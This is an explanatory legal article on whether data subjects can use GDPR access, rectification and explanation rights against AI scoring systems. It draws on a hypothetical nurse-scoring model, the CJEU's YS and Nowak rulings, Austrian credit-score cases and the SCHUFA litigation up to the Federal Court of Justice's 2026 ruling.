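# Access rights of data subjects to AI systems trained on their data

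## What a right of access could reach in an AI system

The right of access is a person's right to learn from an organisation whether it uses data about them, to receive a copy of those data, and to find out what the organisation does with them. European lawmakers included a limited version in a 1995 directive and later added the right to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its present form is Article 15 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The law protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. That person is the data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. Most of the complaints and queries that Ireland's Data Protection Commission receives concern access, according to its *Data Subject Access Requests*.

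To answer an access request about an ordinary customer file, the controller looks up a name and prints the entry. An AI system has no single entry to print, because it may have been trained on a person's data, may use their data as input every day, and may produce new data about them.

### Four things a person might ask to see

In a hypothetical case, a nurse named Marta finds work through a staffing agency, which uses a vendor's software to estimate how likely each nurse is to turn up for a shift. The vendor built the software from three years of the agency's shift records, including Marta's. Every night the software takes in the latest records and recalculates each nurse's score, and the agency's app offers urgent shifts only to nurses who score above 70 percent. Marta scores 62 percent and stops receiving these offers.

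Marta might ask for the training records about her. These are rows in a file, each describing one past shift and whether the nurse came. The agency, the vendor or both hold them. Whoever prepares such a file often removes the names, which makes Marta's rows harder to find. The United Kingdom's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the view in 2019 that such rows may still be personal data, according to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on AI and data subject*.

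She might ask for the trained model. Training is a search for numbers, the model's parameters, that bring its estimates close to what really happened. The program makes an estimate for a past shift, compares it with the record, nudges the parameters to shrink the error, and goes through the rows again and again. A very simple model might end up like this:

z = 2 − 0.8c − 0.3a + 0.1m

probability of turning up = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

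Here c is the number of late cancellations in the past ninety days, a the number of late arrivals, and m the number of months a nurse has been with the agency. The model consists of the formula and its four numbers, 2, −0.8, −0.3 and 0.1. None of these numbers is about Marta in particular, though her rows helped to set them. The vendor typically keeps the model to itself, so the agency sends in records and gets back scores. Large language models have billions of parameters, and training text can sometimes be extracted from them, so it is disputed whether a model can itself contain personal data.

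A right of access could also reach the system's outputs and inferences about Marta. With three cancellations, one late arrival and twelve months with the agency, her z is 0.5 and her probability about 0.62. That probability is an inference, a new statement about her that the software derived from other data and nobody observed. The agency stores it, perhaps beside a label such as "unreliable". How far such judgements count as the personal data of the person judged is a question the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first considered in cases unrelated to AI.

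The last thing a right of access could reach is the logic, meaning an account of how Marta's facts led to her result. She would learn from it that cancellations weigh most, and that with two of them instead of three she would have scored about 79 and kept her offers. She could learn this without seeing the vendor's code. Often someone would first have to write the account, and an accurate one is hard to write for a model with millions of parameters.

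### What the law lets her demand

Marta can start by e-mailing the agency. She needs no special form or reason, and the first copy is free, as the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB's) *Right of access* (2025) explains for lay readers. The EDPB brings together Europe's national data protection regulators (the supervisory authorities). Its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) interpret the law more fully. They do not bind the courts, but they show how the regulators who handle complaints understand Article 15.

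On that reading, the agency must confirm whether it is using data about her. It must also give her access to the data, normally as a copy, and a summary is not enough. It must also tell her why it is using the data, who receives it, how long it will keep it, what rights she has, and, if the data did not come from her, where it came from. The right to "any available information" on the source matters for systems whose developers gathered their training material from the web.

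The EDPB interprets accessible data to include what people supply, what a service observes (logs, location, clicks), and what a controller derives or infers, such as credit scores and "algorithmic results". Marta's 62 percent would be covered. *How to handle GDPR data access requests in AI-driven personal data processing*, an opinion post published on the OECD's AI site before the EU adopted its AI Act, argues instead that in principle a controller need share neither what a model infers nor the model itself. The EDPB's reading carries more weight in practice, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

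Several other parts of the guidelines matter for AI:

- The controller may not ask why someone wants the data. A dismissed employee may use the right to collect evidence against a former employer.
- It must search all its systems, including those of contractors that process data on its behalf, which in Marta's case would take in the vendor.
- It has no general defence that the search would cost too much effort.
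- It must hand over the data as they stand, errors included. If the agency finds, while answering Marta, that it has kept records for too long, it must show them to her first and delete them afterwards.
- Hundreds of pages of raw log files may satisfy the right on paper and still fail the duty to be intelligible, so the controller may have to explain them.

Article 15(4) limits the right to a copy, which must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, including their trade secrets. The EDPB gives the example of a gamer whose platform has locked his account for cheating. The platform should give him the log entries that led to the ban, with dates, times and any third-party software it detected. It may withhold how its anti-cheat software works, even where that information relates to him, because he could use it to get round the software in future. The EDPB adds that the limit applies to the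 copy of the data and not to the accompanying information about their use. The Court of Justice addressed how trade secrets affect the explanation of an automated decision in the Dun and Bradstreet Austria case.

A separate provision, Article 15(1)(h), entitles people subject to the kind of automated decision-making that Article 22 covers, including profiling, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences for them. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The duty applies "at least in those cases", so whether it extends to others is open to argument.

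Article 22 itself gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand that a human step in, put their own view, and contest the outcome. Whether Marta qualifies depends on whether anyone at the agency really looks at the scores, and on how much the lost shifts matter to her. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a very large web-scraped dataset, points out that building a model does not by itself decide anything about the people in the data. On its analysis, Article 22 applies only when somebody uses the model in ways that profile or affect people.

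Three other rights let a person act on what an access request reveals. Article 16 gives a right to rectification. If one of Marta's three cancellations was actually the hospital's, the agency must correct the record, and her next score will be about 79. Article 17 gives a right to erasure on listed grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully, with exceptions including freedom of expression and legal claims. Article 21 lets a person object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to a use of data that the controller justifies by its legitimate interests or by a public task. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. A person can use these rights without making an access request first, but it is often hard to know what to correct or object to without one.

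The table sets the provisions against the four things Marta might ask for.

| What she asks for | Provisions that may reach it | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training records | Article 15 (copy and source), 16, 17, 21 | Finding her rows, if anyone still has them |
| Trained model | None by name; Articles 15 to 17 only so far as the model contains her personal data | Trade secrets, and doubt about what a model contains |
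| Outputs and inferences | Article 15 (copy), 16, 17, 21 | Disagreement over whether a prediction can be "inaccurate" |
| Logic | Article 15(1)(h); Article 22 for contesting the decision | A firm duty only for solely automated decisions |

Article 12 of the GDPR sets the deadlines. The controller has one month to answer and may take two more for complex or numerous requests, provided it announces the delay and the reasons within the first month. It may refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a fee for it, but it must prove that the request is either. The European Commission proposed to widen this exception in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025. A controller that refuses must give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

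In 2024 thirty supervisory authorities questioned 1,185 controllers about their compliance with the right of access, and about two thirds of the authorities rated it between average and high, according to the EDPB's *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025). These ratings rely on controllers' own answers to a questionnaire, so they probably overstate compliance. The authorities were also surprised at how many controllers reported very few requests, and suspected that some organisations do not recognise access requests. The survey covered controllers of all kinds and did not single out AI.

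### Data that trained a system once and data that keep feeding it

The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* states that people's rights apply wherever an AI system uses personal data, from training to everyday operation. Marta's data are in both stages, but what a request can turn up at each is a separate question.

The vendor used Marta's old shift records to train the software. Once training ended, the model's parameters were fixed and the vendor had no technical need to keep the file. A controller owes the requester only the data it has when the request arrives, and the EDPB accepts that it cannot hand over what it has already deleted under a proper retention policy. So a developer can train a model on someone's records, delete them, and truthfully answer that it holds no file on that person, while the model stays in use. If the vendor kept the file, correcting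 a row in it does not change the model until someone retrains it. If the controller can show that it cannot tell which rows are Marta's, it may decline to act unless she supplies information that identifies them.

Marta's current records arrive every day under her name or staff number, and her score changes with them. Once the oldest cancellation passes ninety days, her score goes from 62 to roughly 79 without anyone editing her file. An answer to her request therefore describes her data at one moment, which the EDPB asks controllers to state. If the agency overwrites its scores every night, a reply three weeks later will show her a newer score instead of the one that led to her losing shifts. The EDPB's guidelines partly address this problem. Controllers with short retention periods should prepare for requests, for example with a tool that lets people download their own data at once, and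 they may not delete data to escape a request. Frequent changes to the data also justify frequent requests. The EDPB would generally accept one every three months to a social media platform, whereas a carpenter who once made someone a table could treat a request every two months as excessive.

Correction also has more effect here, because the next score uses the corrected record. Many systems blur the line between live records and training data, because their operators retrain them on the incoming data. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, count seven states that information passes through in such systems, including collected, inferred, remembered and acted upon, and argue that each one raises different questions about its origin, accuracy and retention. What an access request reaches therefore depends on the state the data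 are in at the time.

### The disputed question

Should people whose data was used to train an AI system, or is fed into it daily, be able to see what the system stores and generates about them, and to contest its inferences?

Those who favour broad access argue that people can only notice a wrong record or score by seeing it, and that they cannot contest a decision without knowing what went into it. The legal article *Tell me something new* similarly argues that rights that do not cover inferences are unlikely to tell people much. Access also helps hold operators to account because people can use it to discover that an organisation is using their data unlawfully. The EDPB regards this as one of the right's main purposes.

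Opponents of broad access cite trade secrets. The European Banking Federation (EBF) objected to the draft guidelines on the grounds that disclosing how banks assess creditworthiness would impede competition between them. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a technology industry association, argued that a duty to give access to all personal data, in whatever format, multiplies controllers' work. Broad access can also harm other people's privacy, because one person's profile may reveal something about the others whose data went into it. Finally, access can be technically difficult. *How to handle GDPR data access requests in AI-driven personal data processing* gives the example of hiring systems, where it can be almost impossible to know which fact about an applicant weighed most.

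## An immigration file and an exam script: when a judgement about a person is that person's data

Marta can see her score under Article 15 only if a judgement counts as the personal data of the person judged. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached opposite results on that question in two disputes over judgements written by people: an immigration officer's analysis in 2014 and an examiner's comments in 2017. Both rulings interpret the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the directive's definition of personal data almost unchanged, so the reasoning applies to the GDPR too.

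### The immigration officer's analysis

When a foreign national applied for a residence permit in the Netherlands, a case officer wrote an internal document called a minute. It set out the applicant's name, nationality, ethnicity, religion and language, the history of the case, and what the applicant had said and submitted. It ended with a "legal analysis" that applied the law to those facts. The analysis could run from a few sentences to several pages, and a long one would discuss whether the officer found the applicant credible.

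Until July 2009 the immigration service gave applicants the minute on request. The minister then ended the practice, arguing that the requests caused too much work, that applicants often misread the analysis, and that officials were recording less of their internal discussion because applicants would see it. From then on applicants received a summary of the personal data in the minute, along with information on where the data came from and who received it.

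Three applicants, whom the courts call YS, M and S, wanted the minute itself. The service had twice rejected YS's application. M and S had received permits without being given reasons. M's permit was based on a risk of serious harm after expulsion, and a Dutch court thought the analysis might have shown why the service had not treated M as a refugee.

In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the CJEU held that the facts about an applicant are personal data, wherever in the minute they appear, but that the legal analysis in itself is not. In the court's view, the analysis is at most information about how the authority assessed the applicant's situation and applied the law to it. The court also reasoned that the purpose of access is to let people check that their data are correct and lawfully used, and have them corrected or erased if necessary. It thought an applicant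 could check a date of birth in this way, but not a legal analysis. Access to the analysis would therefore amount to a right to see administrative documents, which the directive did not create. The European Commission and the Greek and Austrian governments, among others, had argued that an analysis of a particular person's situation is about that person.

The service also did not have to give the applicants a copy of the minute, because a full and intelligible summary of their data was enough to satisfy their right of access.

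### The examiner's comments

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, failed the same open-book examination four times. After challenging the last result without success, he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland in May 2010 for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his marked script, saying it contained no personal data. Ireland's data protection commissioner agreed and refused to investigate his complaint. Three Irish courts found against Nowak before the Supreme Court allowed his action to proceed and asked the Court of Justice whether an exam script can be personal data.

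The CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) gave him both his answers and the examiner's comments. The judges read "any information" in the definition of personal data to include opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided that they relate to the person. Information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The comments passed on all three counts:

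- Their content was the examiner's opinion of Nowak's knowledge and competence.
- Their purpose was to record that evaluation.
- Their effect could be to keep him out of the profession.

The comments were Nowak's personal data even though they were also the examiner's, since the same information can relate to several people. The exam questions were not Nowak's data.

The judges distinguished the immigration case only briefly. A candidate's answers and an examiner's comments can be checked for accuracy, corrected and eventually erased, so access to them serves the purposes of data protection law. The distinction is not fully convincing. The Dutch legal analysis seems to pass the test from the Irish case, because it could contain the officer's opinion of the applicant's honesty, the officer wrote it to settle the application, and a permit depended on it. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter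 and Mittelstadt, 2019) describes the legal status of inferences as heavily disputed and finds contradictions in the views of both the Court and the regulators.

The best explanation for the different outcomes is probably that the immigration officer was applying a legal rule to facts, whereas the examiner was measuring something about Nowak. A scoring system is much more like the examiner. Marta's 62 percent is an estimate of her reliability, the agency uses it to evaluate her, and she loses shifts because of it. On the reasoning in Nowak's case, both the score and the label "unreliable" beside it are her personal data.

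### Seeing a judgement and correcting it

Nowak won, but the CJEU added that a candidate cannot use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers afterwards. Whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which the controller collected them. The institute collected Nowak's answers to find out what he knew on the day, and his mistakes showed that, so they were accurate data about him.

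The judges did give examples of inaccuracy. Someone might mix up the scripts and attribute one candidate's answers to another, lose some of the cover sheets, or record comments that do not match the examiner's evaluation. They also accepted that a candidate might be entitled to have the script destroyed once nobody could still challenge the result.

The same examples apply to Marta. She can have the agency correct a wrongly recorded cancellation, or a score in its app that the software never produced. (A chatbot's invention about a named person likewise looks more like a mixed-up script than a wrong answer.) It is much less clear that she can demand a correction because the prediction is poor. Suppose she turns up for her next ten shifts. If her chance of turning up had really been 0.62 each time, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8 percent, so the score was probably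 too low.

Both sides could then rely on the exam ruling. Marta could argue that the agency keeps the score to predict attendance, so a score that predicts badly is inaccurate for that purpose. The agency could reply that, in the judges' example, a comment is inaccurate when it misstates the examiner's evaluation, and that 62 percent is an accurate record of the software's evaluation. The ruling does not settle which argument is right.

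Commentators also disagree. According to Wachter and Mittelstadt, the Article 29 Working Party, the body of regulators that preceded the EDPB, thought people could rectify a prediction by supplying further information that would change it. *Tell me something new* goes through the wording of each GDPR right in turn and places inferred data partly within the right of access, wholly within the right to erasure, and outside the right to rectification.

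Erasing a score is a poor substitute, because the software will calculate a new one from the same records that night. Correcting the records helps only if they are wrong, and a person may object to a judgement based on accurate records. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a job applicant who agrees that an employer has recorded their employment history accurately but disputes that it shows poor integrity.

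### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data, because the rights to know about, correct, delete and object to data are weaker for inferences than for other personal data. On their reading of the case law, people have some control over how organisations collect and process their data but very little over how organisations evaluate them. Anyone who wants to challenge an evaluation has to rely on the law of the field concerned, such as the rules on examinations or asylum.

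They propose a new right to fill this gap, limited to "high-risk" inferences. In the version they prefer, an inference would qualify by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. The second is that it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and is used in an important decision, which would not have to be solely automated.

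Before using such inferences on a large scale, a controller would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
3. whether the data and the methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

At a minimum, it would have to disclose what it intends to infer, how far it relies on proxies for sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, and any counterintuitive connections, such as judging creditworthiness from clicking behaviour. The duty would not cover small-scale experiments, since a controller needs them to produce the evidence. For Marta's score, the third item could mean showing that nurses who score around 62 turn up for about 62% of their shifts. The first would raise the question of whether late cancellations are evidence about a nurse when hospitals cause some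 of them.

After a controller draws an inference, the person could contest it as well as any decision that followed. If the controller has wrongly inferred that someone owns their home, a document will normally correct the error, which benefits both sides. No document can disprove a prediction that someone will default on a loan within five years, but the person could still argue that the data were irrelevant or incomplete or the method unreliable, and offer further information.

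A German provision on credit scoring from 2010, no longer in force, is a precedent for this idea. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data, and it prohibited scores based solely on a person's address.

The *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) objects that "reasonable" is a subjective test, and argues that businesses should be free to draw unreasonable inferences as long as they do not infringe people's rights. It instead recommends a right to negotiate with a human, which would include a right to an explanation because nobody can negotiate without information. The objection about subjectivity is strong against the requirement that an inference be "acceptable", since people will disagree about what is acceptable, but weaker against the requirement that it be reliable, which statisticians know how to test.

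*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends the principle that someone who waives their right to privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from that information. If this is right, inferences violate privacy far less often than people assume. But the principle applies less clearly to information that a person never chose to give up, and it does not resolve a complaint like Marta's, which is that the prediction is wrong and she loses work because of it.

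Wachter and Mittelstadt expect trade secrets and intellectual property law to hinder the new right, and accept that it would have to be balanced against freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They reject the simplest remedy, letting people stop organisations from building models, because it would sacrifice too much public and commercial benefit. They also leave the decision to controllers, who would have to hear Marta's objection but could keep her score at 62. This makes the proposal easier to accept but limits what it could achieve, unless a regulator or court reviews the justification.

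### Where the line runs now

The Court of Justice has since strengthened the right of access. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-487/21* (2023), a press release on a dispute involving the credit information agency CRIF, explains that a copy under the GDPR means a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all the data. The copy can include extracts from documents, or entire documents, where the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively. The summary that the judges accepted in 2014 does not meet this standard.

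In September 2025 the Court ruled in a case about compensation for former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data*, the Court held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to its author, so it can be treated as the author's personal data without examining its content, purpose or effect. The exam case's test of content, purpose or effect still determines whether an opinion is also the personal data of the person it describes. Neither ruling extended the right to correct a judgement.

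California reaches the same result by statute. Its Consumer Privacy Act counts as personal information any inference that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer, such as their preferences, behaviour or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers' right to know covers inferences a business generates internally, although the business need not reveal trade secrets. Californians have also had a right to correct inaccurate personal information since 2023, but, as in Europe, it remains unclear when a prediction is inaccurate. *Tell me something new* notes that Colorado and Washington are similarly explicit about inferred data. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that India's data protection act of 2023 does not distinguish between data that people provide and data that others derive about them.

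An Austrian case tested whether the right of access covers the statistics behind a credit score. In April 2021 a man asked a credit bureau for the data it held on him. He later argued that this included the statistical values used for his score, because the bureau had linked them to his age and place of residence. A federal court agreed in November 2025 and gave the bureau four weeks to disclose them. On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that order, as the trade publication PPC Land reported. It confirmed that a score, like any other probability assigned to an individual, is personal data whether or not it is accurate. But it held that general economic statistics are not personal data, even when a bureau uses them to calculate someone's score.

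*Tell me something new* illustrates the same distinction with teenagers. The statement that 55 percent of teenagers are gamers is not personal data, but the statement that John, a teenager, has a 55 percent chance of being a gamer is John's personal data. The distinction is harder to apply to a figure for a particular age group in a particular district. The figure may describe thousands of people, but the bureau's choice of that figure for this person shows how it has classified them.

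Under the Austrian reasoning, Marta would probably get the input, her three cancellations, and the output, the 62 percent, but not the 0.8 by which the software multiplies every nurse's cancellations. To get that multiplier, she would need the "logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h), a question the Austrian judges left open in this case. In a parallel case on the same day, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that this provision covers only people whom a specific automated decision has actually affected. A mail-order company had looked up the complainant's score in 2019, but the lower court had not established that this led to any decision about him.

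## SCHUFA credit scores: when a score counts as a decision

The Austrian judges required a specific automated decision before anyone could demand an explanation of the logic involved. With credit scores, it is often unclear who makes that decision. In Germany, the credit bureau SCHUFA calculates the score and a bank, phone company or landlord uses it, so each can say the other made the decision. The question reached the Court of Justice in a case brought by a woman whose loan application failed in 2018, and German courts still disagreed about the answer in October 2026.

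### What SCHUFA computes

SCHUFA is Germany's main credit bureau. It holds 943 million records on 67.9 million people and 6 million businesses and handles about 320,000 credit enquiries a day, according to PPC Land. Its business customers report how people keep up with their loans and other contracts, and in return they can get a score that predicts how reliably a new applicant will pay. Lenders, mobile networks, utilities, landlords and shops that sell on invoice use these scores. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), notes that a score can affect both whether a person gets a contract and its terms.

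To calculate a score, SCHUFA places a person in a comparison group of people with similar characteristics and looks at how often members of that group have failed to pay. If 300 out of 10,000 comparable borrowers had defaulted, for example, everyone in the group would score about 97 percent. The real models are more complicated, but they also score a careful payer too low if her group has many defaults, even when her own file is accurate. She cannot find the cause in her own data, because it lies in other people's records and in SCHUFA's choice of group.

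SCHUFA kept its scoring method secret for a long time. Blasek (2025) counted six industry scores based on more than 250 criteria. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest civil court, treated SCHUFA's variables, their weights and the way it formed comparison groups as trade secrets whose protection outweighed people's interest in transparency.

### A refusal that neither company had to explain

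In July 2018 the woman, whom the Court of Justice calls OQ, applied for a loan of 5,000 euros from easyCredit, a product of the German lender TeamBank. SCHUFA sent TeamBank a score of 85.96 percent from a model it had built only for that bank. Read as a probability of repayment, the score implies a default risk of about 14 percent. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. OQ had no negative entries at SCHUFA and had met her mortgage commitments.

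She asked SCHUFA which data had counted and how heavily. SCHUFA sent a general list of the kinds of data it uses for scoring, referred her to the explanations on its website, and declined to reveal the calculation because it was confidential. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the state where SCHUFA has its headquarters. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and a month later she sued the commissioner in the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

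The GDPR made it easy to leave a rejected applicant without an answer, because its firm duty to explain the logic applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Blasek shows the consequence in a diagram of the applicant, the bank and SCHUFA. The bank rejects the applicant because of the score but cannot explain the score, since SCHUFA calculated it. SCHUFA could explain the score, but it maintains that it made no decision and sends general information instead.

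Marta is better off in this respect than an applicant scored by SCHUFA, because her agency controls both the score and the shifts and is responsible for the vendor that calculates the score. SCHUFA is a controller in its own right and works for thousands of companies, so the applicant has to deal with two organisations that each hold part of the explanation.

### The Court of Justice's answer

The Wiesbaden court paused the case in October 2021 and referred a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a case note, summarises the question as whether Article 22(1) applies when a credit information agency gives a third party a probability value about someone.

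On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice answered that it does, provided that the recipient "draws strongly" on the value when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with that person. Stiftung Datenschutz (2024), a German data protection foundation, published slides that go through the reasoning. The judges worked through three conditions:

1. There has to be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of the score. Otherwise companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them, and applicants would lose their protection, including the fuller right of access.
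2. The decision has to rest on automated processing. Scoring is a form of profiling, which nobody disputed.
3. The decision has to have a legal or similarly significant effect. When a consumer applies to a bank for credit, a score that is too low leads to a refusal in nearly all cases.

The first step assumes that the fuller right of access depends on Article 22. Stiftung Datenschutz notes that this is disputed, because the EDPB thinks people should receive information about the logic whenever a controller profiles them. If the EDPB is right, the Article 22 threshold matters much less for explanations. German courts have mostly proceeded as if the fuller right does depend on Article 22.

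The judgment changed little in Germany at first. One reason is that the Federal Data Protection Act has its own provision on scoring, paragraph 31, and Article 22 allows national law to make exceptions. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether paragraph 31 was a valid exception. A second reason is that whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score is a question of fact about how that lender makes decisions. The German text, which is authentic because German was the language of the case, uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively".

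### Back in Wiesbaden

Also on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in two other SCHUFA cases that national courts must be able to fully review a regulator's binding decisions, according to PwC's *EuGH*. The Wiesbaden judges therefore did not have to defer to the Hessian commissioner's view, and in late 2025 they ruled in OQ's favour.

The judges first had to establish how TeamBank used the score. The bank confirmed that it requested a score for every application and used it at several stages of its assessment, but argued that the score was only one factor alongside income and existing debts. The judges considered this reliance sufficient for Article 22. TeamBank had a special model because SCHUFA's standard scores did not predict well enough for easyCredit's riskier customers, and a lender that uses a special model for this reason will give its scores considerable weight.

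The judges then held that SCHUFA's standard disclosures fell short. They relied on the Dun and Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025, in which the Court of Justice had set out what an explanation must contain. By PPC Land's account, SCHUFA had to:

- identify which of OQ's data it had actually used, and why such data help to predict payment
- say whether her neighbourhood had played a part
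- rank the factors, starting with the one that had affected the score most
- describe how changes to individual data points would have altered the result
- explain why 85.96 percent amounted to "significantly increased to high risk".

SCHUFA had said that easyCredit borrowers default more often in general, which did not explain why OQ, with her record, had scored badly. The company could still keep its formulas, coefficients and comparison groups secret. But it had announced in April 2025 that it would publish every criterion and point value of a new score, and the judges saw no plausible reason for it to refuse OQ a detailed explanation of the old one.

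Because OQ had sued the regulator, the court addressed its order to the regulator. According to a summary of the ruling by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the regulator must use its supervisory powers to make SCHUFA comply but may choose how. The judges also gave permission to appeal. Although OQ had won her case, she still did not have the explanation more than seven years after the refusal.

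Her case was also unusually clear, because few lenders commission their own scoring model and few applicants learn how a lender uses one.

### German courts disagree

Other claimants sued SCHUFA directly in the civil courts, which disagreed widely on how much a claimant had to show. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Leipzig held in May 2024 that it was enough to show an abstract risk that the score would determine the outcome, and therefore prohibited the automated calculation and forwarding of scores. Another court awarded a claimant 3,000 euros in damages for several violations. It reasoned that in highly automated, high-volume business a bad SCHUFA result nearly always leads to a refusal, although other factors may matter for larger loans. SCHUFA announced that it would appeal these first-instance judgments.

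Several higher regional courts were stricter. In June 2025, the Nuremberg court held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that the contract must depend decisively on the score, and that a mere possibility of influence is not enough. The Munich court followed in September, writing in *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) that anyone who wants a court to stop the scoring altogether must set out and prove such dependence in the individual case.

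Courts may be strict about the threshold partly because Article 22 is in principle a prohibition, so a score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception covers it. A court that lowers the threshold to help someone get an explanation also casts doubt on whether SCHUFA may send out the score at all.

The Higher Regional Courts of Stuttgart and Dresden disagreed most sharply. According to a legal digest by Berchtold and Sauerhammer, the Stuttgart court held that generating a credit score is profiling but not an automated decision, because the other party to the contract makes the decision. It refused to order disclosure of the specific weights, and it expressly departed from the Dresden court, which had ordered SCHUFA to tell claimants more than it already had. If the Stuttgart court meant that a bureau's score can never be a decision, its view is hard to reconcile with C-634/21,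 where the Court of Justice rejected that argument. The ruling is easier to defend if the court found only that nobody had proved that the other party relied strongly on the score in that case.

The digest advises companies to make sure they can show that a score is only one factor among several. A lender that followed this advice could keep its scores from counting as decisions and leave applicants without an explanation, while refusing mostly the same people as before.

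### The Federal Court of Justice steps in

Four of the Dresden cases reached the BGH, and a fifth settled beforehand. The claimants had each received a copy of their data from SCHUFA in 2023. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the copies included tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, along with the kinds of data used and the default risk attached to each. The claimants still considered the method opaque, and also wanted SCHUFA to pay their pre-trial legal costs. The regional courts dismissed the claims, and the Dresden appeal court then allowed them in part.

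On 21 October 2026 the BGH set aside the Dresden judgments to the extent that they went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. According to *SCHUFA-Score* (Bergmann 2026), it found that the Dresden court had not examined closely enough whether an automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect had been made. SCHUFA has to explain a score only when the score is decisive for something with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a contract.

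The claimant bears the burden of proof, but the BGH made it easy to meet. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision about a contract soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, points out that an outsider could almost never prove how much weight a company had given to a score.

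A refused applicant can get the first half of this proof through an ordinary access request and the second half from the refusal letter. The copies that SCHUFA sent in 2023 listed the scores it had passed to enquiring companies in the previous twelve months, so an applicant who asks in time will probably find the enquiry there. A presumption of this kind can normally be rebutted. SCHUFA might try to show that the lender refused because of the applicant's income, but it would need the lender's help.

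*SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports from the court's announcement that the information SCHUFA sent in 2023 is not enough if a claimant was significantly affected. The BGH did not settle how detailed the explanation has to be. SCHUFA owes the claimants nothing further until the judges in Dresden have determined whether each of them was significantly affected. The claimants may also reword requests that were too vague.

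German news sites reported the ruling under opposite headlines. Bergmann's described a stronger right to information, and Nicolas's described a win for the data collectors. Both headlines are defensible, because the claimants lost judgments that had been partly in their favour but no longer have to prove what happened inside a lender, which was the main obstacle in Munich and Nuremberg.

The ruling does little for people whom no company has turned down. On this reading, someone who wants to understand their score before applying for a mortgage has no claim to the fuller explanation. It is also uncertain which consequences are serious enough to qualify. Being refused a loan probably is, having to pay in advance for a pair of shoes probably is not, and a higher interest rate is somewhere in between.

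### SCHUFA's new score

All these disputes concern a method that SCHUFA has begun to replace. Since March 2026 it has used a score based on twelve published criteria instead of a basic score dating from 2008. The new score is the sum of the points for each criterion, so people can calculate their own. Among the criteria, Bergmann mentions payment problems, the age of a person's oldest bank contract, and an existing property loan, which earns up to 55 points.

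An additive score is much easier to question than the old kind because a change in one criterion changes the total by the difference in points, regardless of the person's other data. In a model with interactions, the effect of an extra credit card might depend on someone's age or number of loans, and only a person with the whole formula could work it out. Applicants can now learn how their data affect their score before any company has refused them, which is earlier than the BGH's ruling would entitle them to.

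Applicants also can't tell from the published points where a particular lender sets its cut-off, or whether 55 points is a fair reward for having a mortgage. Someone who moved to Germany last year will have a new bank contract however carefully they handle money. According to a parliamentary question, printed with the government's reply of May 2026 by the Bundestag (2026), the new model leaves the structural problems unsolved and people still depend on assessments they can hardly follow. The old method will remain in use until the end of 2028, so for two more years a company may refuse someone because of an old score even though the new one on their phone looks fine.

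PwC Legal presents the reform as a response to concerns about transparency that grew after the Court of Justice's rulings. If so, the lawsuits have so far helped the public, by putting pressure on SCHUFA, more than they have helped the plaintiffs.

### Two other thresholds

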